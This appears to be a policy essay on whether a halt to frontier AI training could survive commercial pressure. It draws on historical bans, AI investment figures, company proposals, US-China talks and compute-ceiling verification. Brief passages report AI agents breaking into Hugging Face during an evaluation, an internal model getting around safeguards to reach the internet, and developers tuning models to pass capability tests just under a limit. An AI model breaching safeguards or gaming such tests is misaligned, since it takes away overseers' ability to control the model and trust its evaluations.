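The Allies were stricter with aircraft. They banned German companies from building any aircraft for most of the period from 1920 to 1922, and then allowed only small, slow ones. An aircraft counted as military if, for instance, it could fly faster than 170 km/h or higher than 4,000 metres. Of these cases, this is the closest to a ceiling on what a civilian technology can do. German manufacturers got around the rules by moving abroad. Dornier built flying boats in Italy, and Junkers opened a factory near Moscow that made military aircraft. The Allies dropped the limits in 1926.

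Germany had lost a war and had no real choice, so the case is weak evidence of what countries would agree to voluntarily. It is better evidence about enforcement, because inspectors with far more power than any modern treaty would give them still could not keep military work out of civilian factories.

### Were the profits already gone?

| | Forbidden value | Substitutes | Verification | Outcome |
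|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Peaceful nuclear explosions** | Small and mostly speculative | Ordinary explosives, drilling and mining | Instruments can detect most explosions but not their purpose | None since 1988, though the ban is not formally in force |
| **US reprocessing** | $18 billion by 2000, on supporters' figures | Fresh uranium and storage of used fuel | Simple, because the US government was restraining its own companies | Lifted in 1981, but the industry did not return; other countries carried on |
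| **CFCs** | Sales of a few billion dollars a year, plus the cost of changing equipment | Ready within about a decade, at a higher price | Governments report production; scientists measure the air | Almost complete, with some cheating |
| **German arms production** | Arms sales and, for a time, most aircraft | Civilian work for the same factories | Surprise visits by inspectors | Secret production at home and abroad |

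A sceptic could reply that governments stopped these activities only once they no longer looked profitable. This fits peaceful nuclear explosions fairly well. The United States pressed for a ban after its own programme had failed, and China had no programme. The Soviet offer of 1977 is a partial exception, because Soviet engineers were still carrying out several explosions a year. But their largest project, a canal to carry northern river water towards the Volga, had already lost support, partly because the sides of a test crater had slumped.

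The objection is also partly right about reprocessing. The halt may even have saved investors from losing more money. But Ford and Carter did not know in 1976 and 1977 how poor the business would turn out to be, and supporters were still forecasting large benefits. Politicians have to act on forecasts, so halting an activity that people wrongly expect to be valuable is still some evidence that governments will give up expected gains. The halt may also have helped make reprocessing unprofitable. A company that had watched two presidents stop its industry would have been reluctant to invest again even after a third allowed it.

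CFCs are the clearest counterexample to the idea that governments ban only products whose profits are already fading. Sales were growing when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and the chemicals worked very well. A sceptic can still point out that the largest producers expected to earn money from the replacements. This suggests that a ban is easier to accept when the companies that lose a product can sell its successor.

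We cannot estimate from these cases how likely a halt on a profitable technology is to succeed. They are famous because something stopped, while governments that privately considered a ban and rejected it as too expensive may have left little record. Even if the three voluntary cases were a random sample and all counted as successes, which is a generous reading of the American halt on reprocessing, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 37%.

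These cases do show that governments can stop a civilian activity that people expect to be profitable, and that companies will sometimes help. But none of the voluntary cases involved something both very valuable and hard to replace. That may be because governments refuse to give up such things, or because they have never had a strong enough reason to try. The ozone case came closest to providing one, with estimated benefits of more than a hundred times the cost.

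## What would a halt on frontier AI training cost, and how has that shaped the politics?

The cost of a halt on frontier AI training is much harder to estimate than the cost of giving up CFCs, which American officials were able to estimate in 1988. This is partly because people who discuss a halt often confuse four quantities: what AI companies earn now, what the industry invests, what its shares are worth, and what AI may eventually add to the economy.

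### The size of the AI economy

Present revenue is the smallest of these. OpenAI reported annualised revenue (recent monthly sales multiplied by twelve) of more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, and Anthropic reported $14 billion in February 2026. Both figures have surely grown a lot since. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI model developers had grown extremely fast and now produced a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. Most firms still used AI lightly or not at all.

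Investment is far larger than revenue. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the economist Furman (2026) puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Even if OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue had grown tenfold since those reports, it would be about $340 billion, less than half that spending. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects $10.3 trillion of American investment between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the country spent on railways or canals during their booms.

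So far this spending has added little to American output. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model to estimate what would have happened without the increase in data-centre spending since mid-2024. By the third quarter of 2026 the increase had reached 1.3% of GDP. About three-quarters of it went on imports, which create output and jobs abroad, so it raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. The boom in share prices also made households richer and more willing to spend, and together the two effects raised GDP by about 0.6%. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) had also found that AI investment in 2025 contributed much less to growth than to demand.

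Share prices give a much bigger number. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, offering 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. The price rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Within a week the shares had fallen below $83, but by 4 December they were about 45% above the offering price, Fortune reported. A share price already includes the profits that investors expect, so adding Anthropic's market value to its future profits counts the same money twice.

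The expected gains from AI are the largest amount at stake in a halt, and the least certain. In the critical essay *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic has advertised a total market of $30 trillion, about nine-tenths of what the American economy produces in a year. Anthropic was about to sell shares, so it had a strong reason to choose a large number. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, a benefit that sales figures would not capture well.

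Measured gains are tiny by comparison. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a productivity measure, adjusted for how hard people and machines are worked, that grew by 0.07% in the year to early 2026. Furman sees possible signs of higher productivity from AI but calls them "debatable and not large". These figures mostly reflect older models, and new technologies often take years to show up in productivity statistics, so they are weak evidence of what better models would add.

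### What a halt would take away

| | Latest figure | Effect of a training halt | Who would lose most |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Present revenue** | Tens of billions of dollars a year at least | Mostly continues | Developers, gradually |
| **Investment** | About $840 billion a year in the United States | Falls, but companies still need data centres to run existing models | Chip makers, builders and lenders |
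| **Share prices** | Anthropic: $1.75 trillion after its first day | Probably fall, by an unknown amount | Shareholders |
| **Expected gains** | Unknown | Arrive later, or never if the halt is permanent | Users, patients and countries still waiting for access |

Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, developers could keep selling their existing models. Their profits might rise for a while, because they would stop paying for large training runs and no newcomer could legally train a model to match theirs. Competition currently pushes them to keep spending on training. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Over a longer halt, developers would lose the growth their investors have paid for.

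A halt would hurt chip makers sooner. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion, of which about two-thirds, or $5.5 billion, is for computing equipment. How much chip makers lost would depend on how many of those chips companies still wanted for running existing models. Lenders could lose money too, because a half-built campus that its developer no longer needed could be worth less than the loan. The five biggest American spenders on data centres will probably invest more than $800 billion in 2026, more than their operations bring in, so the industry increasingly relies on leases, private credit and other debt.

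Much of the output lost in a halt would be foreign. On Furman's figures, the AI boom has increased American equipment imports by about 1% of GDP, or roughly $340 billion a year. Taiwan and South Korea make most of the advanced chips and memory, so a halt would hurt them much more than the United States, relative to the size of their economies. If only the United States and China negotiated the treaty, some of its largest costs would fall on countries that had no part in the negotiations.

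Some people would gain from a halt. Carollo and colleagues found that demand from data centres had pushed up the price of memory chips, which other computer buyers also pay. Furman argues that the boom has also raised interest rates, making housing harder to finance. Construction workers and electricians would lose jobs on data centres, while workers whom future models might replace would keep their jobs for longer. AI's effects on employment have been small and mixed so far, so it is hard to say which group is larger.

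During a halt, users would keep today's chatbots and coding tools but lose future improvements. For someone with an incurable disease, those improvements may be worth more than everything AI does now. Countries where few people use AI today could still catch up by adopting existing models, so some of the benefits they are waiting for would remain available.

### Estimates of the cost

No published figure is a sound estimate of what a halt would cost. The nearest is Furman's simulation of a different event, in which the extra data-centre spending ends and AI shares lose their gains. American growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. In an economy of about $34 trillion, that is roughly $170 billion of lost output in the first year and $250 billion in the second, which would hurt but fall far short of a recession. Relative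 to the economy, the first-year loss would be about two and a half times the cost of the 1985 export controls, which the National Academies estimated at about 0.2% of GDP.

The simulation assumes that the Federal Reserve responds to a slump in its usual way, and that people form expectations from past data without looking ahead to what AI might do. It also leaves out any productivity gains from the new data centres. It exaggerates the cost of a halt in one respect, since companies would still build some data centres to serve customers. But a sudden legal ban could cause defaults among the heavily indebted projects that Van Nieuwerburgh describes, and a standard economic model may not capture how those defaults would spread. Furman calls the result the output of one model and "not the definitive truth".

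If data-centre spending keeps rising by half a percent of GDP each year, Furman expects it to lift American GDP by about 0.7% by the end of 2028, not counting any effect from share prices. A halt that began now would forgo some of that gain.

The long-run cost is uncertain because the delay formula and Gan's scenario, both described earlier, give the loss only as a percentage of AI's future benefits, and nobody knows what those benefits are worth. Even a short halt would cause a very large loss if AI would otherwise soon cure cancer, but little loss after the initial slump if AI mostly makes office work a bit faster.

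Who would lose from a halt may matter more politically than how much they would lose. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in American share values since ChatGPT appeared. Losses this concentrated give a few very rich firms a strong reason to lobby against a halt, while its possible benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe, is spread over everyone.

### Companies asking for limits

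Many leaders and employees of the leading AI companies asked for more restraint during 2026, which suggests that commercial value does not work as a simple veto. In June Amodei called for mandatory safety testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They asked for the means to slow down later, which is much less than a halt now.

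The mood changed further after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. In an essay on 12 September, Amodei argued that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could cause a catastrophe, and that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among democratic countries, and then an attempt to include authoritarian ones. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all backed the general direction (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

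OpenAI had already paused some of its work. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the second pause followed an incident in which an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. A company can evidently stop training for a few days at its own expense. But eleven days is too short for rivals to take many customers, so the pauses are weak evidence about a halt lasting years.

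Anthropic went further on 30 November. It delayed the main training of its next generation of models from November until at least January, although no incident had forced it to. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improved, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, Constantin reports. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research on better models, and the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

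Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If the first-day valuation is right, Anthropic has about 18 billion shares, so the rise added roughly $130 billion to its value. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning's trading and the shares had been volatile since the offering. Investors may also have expected that rivals would have to slow down. Still, on a purely commercial account, the shares should have fallen.

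On the same day, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, under which companies would prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

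None of these proposals is a halt. In September Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and in November called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons were that authoritarian states might build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. The companies' appeals are therefore good evidence that commercial value does not block all regulation, but much weaker evidence that the companies would accept a treaty that stopped their main research for years.

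### Rules that protect incumbents

Some critics think the companies are asking for limits because limits would help them. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that a large developer can spread the fixed cost of audits over one family of models, but small companies with many custom models cannot. Karpf, who wants much stricter control of the industry than Sacks, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

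Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, and Sacks warned that this would eventually catch ordinary startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The arithmetic supports this. H200 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed would take about 7 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁵ operations. At $3 per chip-hour, that costs around $21 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. But models that are cheap to train can be dangerous, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards, so a higher threshold might exempt some models that need oversight.

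Other parts of Amodei's plan fit the accusation less well. A company seeking protection would usually want a single federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei opposing both. In September, Sacks challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic has now done so to some extent, but its voluntary 14-day wait is much shorter than the one it wants the law to impose on everyone. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission, while Mowshowitz replies that it does so only sometimes.

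Outsiders cannot determine the companies' motives, which may be mixed. If Sacks is right, the argument that commercial interests can veto a halt gets weaker, because the richest firms can profit from restraint and will lobby for it. But DuPont, which came to support limits on CFCs, had substitutes to sell. AI companies would have no better product to offer during a long halt on training, so their support for mild limits might disappear as soon as somebody proposed severe ones.

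### Voters, Congress and falling shares

Voters seem willing to accept slower progress. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible. The question did not mention jobs, pensions or medical treatments that people might lose, so support for an actual halt could be much lower. Berkowitz reported that by September 2026 data centres were unpopular and legislators had begun to see an electoral advantage in cracking down.

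In September neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act on the chief executives' appeals, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. This delay shows little, because those weeks included the midterm elections, and governments took thirteen years to get from the first warning about CFCs to the Montreal Protocol.

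By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which the newsletter Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
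- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of them is law, and none would impose an immediate halt on training.

A much harsher bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would outlaw building more AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports, according to Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which opposes it. Such a ban is a crude way to stop frontier training, because companies could keep training in the data centres they already have, while hospitals and shops that only wanted to run existing models would find computing power scarcer. It could therefore sacrifice more civilian value than a ceiling on training runs and remove less of the danger.

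Investors took the possibility of restraint seriously. On 5 November the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record. Reuters's *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed this to worries about financing and returns on AI spending, and to fears that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. An index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

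This slump could push politicians either way. Shareholders have less to lose from a halt once prices have fallen, but a government that has just watched a crash may fear causing another. The appeals of 30 November and the bills in Congress came after the worst day, so falling shares did not end the discussion, though they may have made it more cautious. It is too early to tell, and many of the same investors were also worried about AI companies' debts, which had little to do with regulation.

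### The talks with China

Governments also resist limits because they fear that a rival will ignore them. According to Berkowitz, Amodei argued in September that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, describes the same problem from both sides, arguing that Beijing would have every reason to cheat if it restrained its own developers but suspected that American laboratories were continuing in secret.

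When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, they agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and to a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), though some experts thought the working-level contacts useful.

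Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called this one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Neither summit produced a limit on training.

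The Shenzhen agreement restricts one military use and leaves companies free to build and sell whatever they like, so the commercial value it forbids is close to zero. This fits the idea that governments agree first on limits that cost business nothing. But a limit on training would also have required each side to give up a possible military advantage and to trust the other about how it used its data centres. Either requirement could have prevented an agreement even if AI earned no money.

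Opponents of a pause mostly give security reasons. Free Beacon argues that no sensible leader would give up advanced tools for defending computer networks while other countries are attacking them. Sacks warned on 12 September that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. People with commercial motives can use such arguments, and Sacks has also objected to the cost for startups. A government worried only about Chinese AI would probably not have approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies. Commercial interests evidently have some influence, but the rivalry is real enough that compensating companies for their losses would not by itself produce a treaty.

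Wagman suggests negotiating over when to slow AI development instead of how fast it should go. The two countries would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does itself, and would slow or stop specified work once those signs appeared. Companies would find this easier to accept than an immediate halt, because they would lose nothing until then. But a jump in AI's ability to do research is also what investors are hoping for, so the agreement might take effect when stopping would cost the companies most.

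## Can dangerous AI development be separated from commercial AI?

Wagman's idea of slowing down once warning signs appear works only if governments can tell dangerous AI development from commercial development. The agreements that left room for industry all had some way to distinguish dangerous activity from civilian activity. Reactor fuel needs far less enrichment than bomb material, and a hospital needs far less nitrogen mustard than an army. Even under the Allies' crude rules for German aircraft, inspectors could measure a plane's speed.

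Governments argued over these lines for years and drew some of them awkwardly. But each line separated a good deal of lawful business from most of the danger.

### One training run, two kinds of capability

Training a frontier model adjusts a single set of numbers, the model's weights, to improve its performance on a huge mixture of text, code and tasks, so the same training can produce both commercial and dangerous abilities. A model that learns to find flaws in software can help the owner repair them or help an intruder get in. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel has to enrich it further to make bomb material, and inspectors may notice the extra work, whereas an AI developer may not need to do any.

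Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, describe a model that writes a legal brief, drafts a phishing campaign and helps design proteins in a single day, with no change that an inspector could see. (They acknowledge that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of that passage.) They conclude that the United States should deny chips to its rivals and develop AI as fast as it can. The example is a good argument against a treaty that permits some uses of a model and bans others, but a weaker one against a treaty that stops developers from making the model at all.

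Developers can try to remove a dangerous skill from a model after training, a method called unlearning. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), the standard techniques also damage harmless scientific skills, because dangerous and harmless skills use the same vocabulary, reasoning and weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise finds that unlearning makes models safer but removes some useful capability.

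A newer method, described in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), separates the skills during training by adding modules to a model and directing what it learns from hazardous material into them. The developer can then switch a module on for approved researchers and leave it off for everyone else, without paying for two training runs. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, the separation improved with model size. Frontier models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, so the result is promising but far from proof that the method would work on them.

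Modules would probably help most with specialised knowledge that few paying customers need, such as how to make a virus more dangerous. Supporters of a halt, however, worry most about a model that can plan, write software and do AI research well enough to escape human control. Customers pay for planning and software, so a developer who put those skills in a locked module would have little left to sell.

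### Does the dead zone cover a limit on training?

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". Military AI will probably look like civilian AI from the outside, since any sign of its purpose lies in the code. Inspectors would therefore need access to the inner workings of each system. But AI will also be part of many weapons and products, so governments will refuse that access for fear of exposing all of them. Vaynman and Volpe expect these challenges to remain even if governments agree on what AI can do and how dangerous it is.

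This argument concerns the difficulty of telling military systems from civilian ones, but a limit on all large training runs does not require that distinction. A run that trains a chatbot and a run that trains a targeting system would both be illegal if they exceeded the limit. Inspectors would need to know how much computation a run used and whether the chips were training a model or running a finished one. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors can often tell the two apart without reading any code.

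Size also makes the largest sites hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres down to about 10,000 top-end chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. For today's frontier runs, then, the technology is widely useful and full of secrets, but easy to recognise. That makes it look more like battleships, which states have limited, than cyber weapons.

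A rule that ignores the purpose of a training run is easier to verify, but it bans chatbots along with targeting systems, so it forbids much more economic value than a ban on military AI would. Negotiators could reduce that loss by exempting medical or industrial models. But inspectors would then have to judge purpose again, because they would need to decide whether a large "medical" model was really a general one.

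### Visible clusters and hidden work

Inspections meant only to measure a training run may reveal much more. Daley (2026) accepts in *Proving the Negative* that a cluster of thousands of chips is a visible industrial site with a large power supply. But the same cluster may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. Records of its chips, connections and network traffic could show how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and how a laboratory organises its most valuable work.

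Daley expects these problems to make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts the data it hands over, which makes the other side less certain of its compliance. Opponents of the agreement then use the uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analytical tools might reveal more cheating, but they would also reveal more secrets in records that seemed harmless when released.

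How much uncertainty governments accept is partly a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were at issue because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but technical measurements could not settle how many inspections were enough. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

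Daley proposes "filterability" to keep inspections from leaking unrelated information. A monitoring system should separate the proof of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. This goes further than managed access, which lets a chemical plant cover unrelated equipment. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole system would withstand a hostile state.

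Daley discusses an agreement under which both countries would declare large training runs but keep developing AI. Under a halt, a stolen training method, unlike a military secret, would lose much of its value because the thief could not lawfully use it on a large scale. It would still be valuable to a government that planned to cheat or expected the halt to end.

### Who drew the nuclear lines?

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, argues that nuclear technology, like AI, came without a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Röhrlich points out that most nuclear crises were disputes about where that line lay. Governments adopted the rules they could agree on, not the most foolproof ones available. The long dispute over Iran's uranium enrichment fits this account well.

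Negotiators may not be able to draw a lasting line between dangerous and commercial AI. The nuclear deal with Iran capped uranium enrichment at 3.67%, a physical quantity, and uranium enriched to that level will be no closer to a weapon in ten years than it is now. An AI agreement could cap the computation used to train a model, but the same 10²⁴ operations produce a more capable model every year, so a fixed cap would allow increasingly capable models after the agreement was signed.

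Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics cited in the review object to the comparison because AI is a general-purpose technology, it consists largely of software, and private companies lead its development. Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can still be useful because it gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, cautionary examples of schemes that failed, and an easier way to discuss radical proposals such as international ownership.

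Several of these works treat chips as the counterpart of uranium, because a few companies make them and officials can count them. Hatz notes that this comparison has limits, since chips give off no radiation that would help inspectors find them and a leaked model has no direct nuclear parallel. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites a similar objection, that nothing in the nuclear world resembles releasing a general capability to the public.

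Hatz's review probably makes the comparison look more useful than specialists as a whole find it. It included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, so scholars who thought the exercise pointless were less likely to be included. But the review seems right to conclude that nuclear history can suggest what to count without guaranteeing that the count will work.

### A ceiling on computation

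Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but their draft treaty limits computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Even fairly small companies could reach the treaty's thresholds. The table shows how long it would take to reach each one on 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit, and what that would cost at $3 per chip-hour.

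| Operations | Rule above this level | Time on 16 H100s | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Needs approval and monitoring | 1 week | $8,400 |
| 10²³ | Banned for further training of existing models | 10 weeks | $84,000 |
| 10²⁴ | Banned for new models | 2 years | $840,000 |

A company planning a $10,000 training run would have to submit all its code and training data, use only methods on an approved list, and wait for written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, either of whom could refuse. Many businesses that have never thought of themselves as AI developers would find this intolerable, and it would expose the kind of secret that Dixie Chemical worried about.

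The draft places few restrictions on companies that sell existing models or narrow medical tools, so they do much better. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ operations each. Anyone can download many of these models, so the draft does not try to withdraw them and only stops developers from training them much further.

Scher and colleagues compare their ceiling with the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and with the tonnage limits on warships. Commercially, it is more like the American limits on computer exports in the 1990s, which also set a numerical threshold for civilian machines. Officials kept raising that threshold as ordinary computers improved. An AI ceiling would have to go down as the technology improved, and each reduction would outlaw training that had previously been legal. The proposed treaty's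 technical body could lower the ceiling immediately for 30 days, but after that either the United States or China could veto the change.

How fast the limit on computation would have to fall is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. At the slow rate, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in about two years and 100 in a little over six. At the fast rate, it would need only 100 chips in 20 months, and intelligence agencies would have little hope of finding it. To enforce its limits on research, the draft would rely on whistleblowers and on interviews with the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do such research. This method would fail if AI systems could do the research themselves.

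A violator could also split one training run across many small sites. A government with $500 million could buy 1,000 groups of 16 H100s, each just small enough to escape monitoring. If the groups could work together without losing speed, they would match the computation used to train Grok 4 in a year. The draft forbids linking them in this way, and slow connections would make the run much slower, but researchers are working on methods that need less communication. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but admits that a competent adversary might evade the traffic checks.

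How much commercial value survives depends on how well the monitoring works. If inspectors cannot be sure what a group of chips is doing, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off. Companies could therefore lose their existing products as well as their future ones if verification fails.

The exemption for existing models depends on those models being safe to run. Barnett, who works with Scher at MIRI, counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help develop a dangerous successor. In August 2026 Barnett still considered existing systems safe enough to run. But if a model already on sale can do a large part of an AI researcher's job, inspectors would have to check what customers used it for, and the simple ceiling would lose its main advantage.

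### Limits that wait for a dangerous capability

Governments could instead let development continue until a model shows a specified ability. Finke's examples include a model copying itself without help, carrying out serious cyberattacks, or doing a large share of today's intellectual work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "Compute Pause Button", also discusses different measures that could trigger a pause. Amodei's plan to test models and let the government block dangerous ones is similar in some ways.

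Before the trigger is met, companies would train, sell and do research much as they do now, apart from the cost of testing, so the rules would block almost no economic value. After it is met, companies would have to restrict access to the model that met it and stop training anything more capable, but they could keep selling older models.

The nearest precedent is the Allies' speed limit for German aircraft. Engineers could estimate an aircraft's speed before it was built, and the Allies could dismantle any that was too fast. AI developers usually learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then they may be unable to prove that they have deleted it. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest freely available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable disk. A model that needed 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run.

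Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control the use of AI as well as its development. They would need to monitor even small clusters, where many innocent customers do their work. A trigger could therefore cost commerce far more than an early ceiling. Negotiators could reduce this risk by setting the trigger well below the point of danger, but then they would ban some safe, profitable models.

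Better algorithms undermine a capability limit less than they undermine a compute ceiling, because a capability test measures the same thing however little compute the developer used. They do make a secret run easier to hide, but evasion of the tests is the greater worry. A company with billions at stake could train its model to fall just short of the limit on the official tests, and Finke notes that nobody has a definition of capability levels that would withstand such efforts. Some models also become more capable when they run for longer, so one that passes a short test may exceed the limit when a customer pays to run it longer.

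Finke also points out that governments may disagree about which abilities are too valuable to restrict, and no test can resolve that disagreement. A model that can do most office work, which the companies are trying to build, would set off the alarm in Finke's example.

### Sharing the benefits

A government that gives up developing AI loses less if it still receives the results. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model such a deal between a leading state and a laggard. In each period, both states decide whether to do research. Research may produce a discovery that earns money from then on, and may also cause an accident that hurts both states. The leader keeps all the income from what it alone knows, and the two split the income from what both know. Any discovery could turn out to be "transformative AI", which ends the race with a lasting gain for the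 winner and a lasting loss for the loser.

Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side breaks the deal, both resume racing.

Whether this works depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up, sometimes without being offered anything. If they are worth more, a deal may be possible only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In Stafford and Trager's main example, both sides accept a deal when the gap is two discoveries. With a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake the leader, and with a gap of three or more, the leader feels safe enough to stop sharing. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, no gap allows a deal.

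This is because a laggard in the example profits from research even with no hope of winning the race. It has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and on the paper's assumptions the income from that chance is worth about 3.4 units today. The research costs 1 unit, plus 0.25 for the accidents it may cause at home, so the expected income is nearly three times the total cost. The large c in the earlier two-state game creates the same difficulty, because near-term commercial value keeps countries developing AI even when they cannot hope for a decisive advantage.

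The obvious precedent is the NPT's peaceful-use bargain, which Stafford and Trager use as their case study. They argue that the promise of civilian technology was essential to winning over states that would have to forgo nuclear weapons. The West German case suggests that security mattered more than access to civilian technology.

But the deal in the model is not a halt, because the leader continues until it reaches transformative AI and keeps all its commercial research. The laggard's companies sell shared technology and give up their own research. China and the United States would each want to be the leader, so the deal would work better as an offer from both of them to all other countries. Scher and colleagues include a version of this offer, since only members of their treaty could buy AI chips.

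Sharing the technology can also spread the danger. Dodge and Hochberg argue that Atoms for Peace did this. Stafford and Trager acknowledge the studies linking civilian nuclear aid to weapons programmes, but their model assumes that the leader has already made the shared technology safe. In practice, recipients could retrain a shared AI model for other purposes, and better algorithms would make retraining cheaper.

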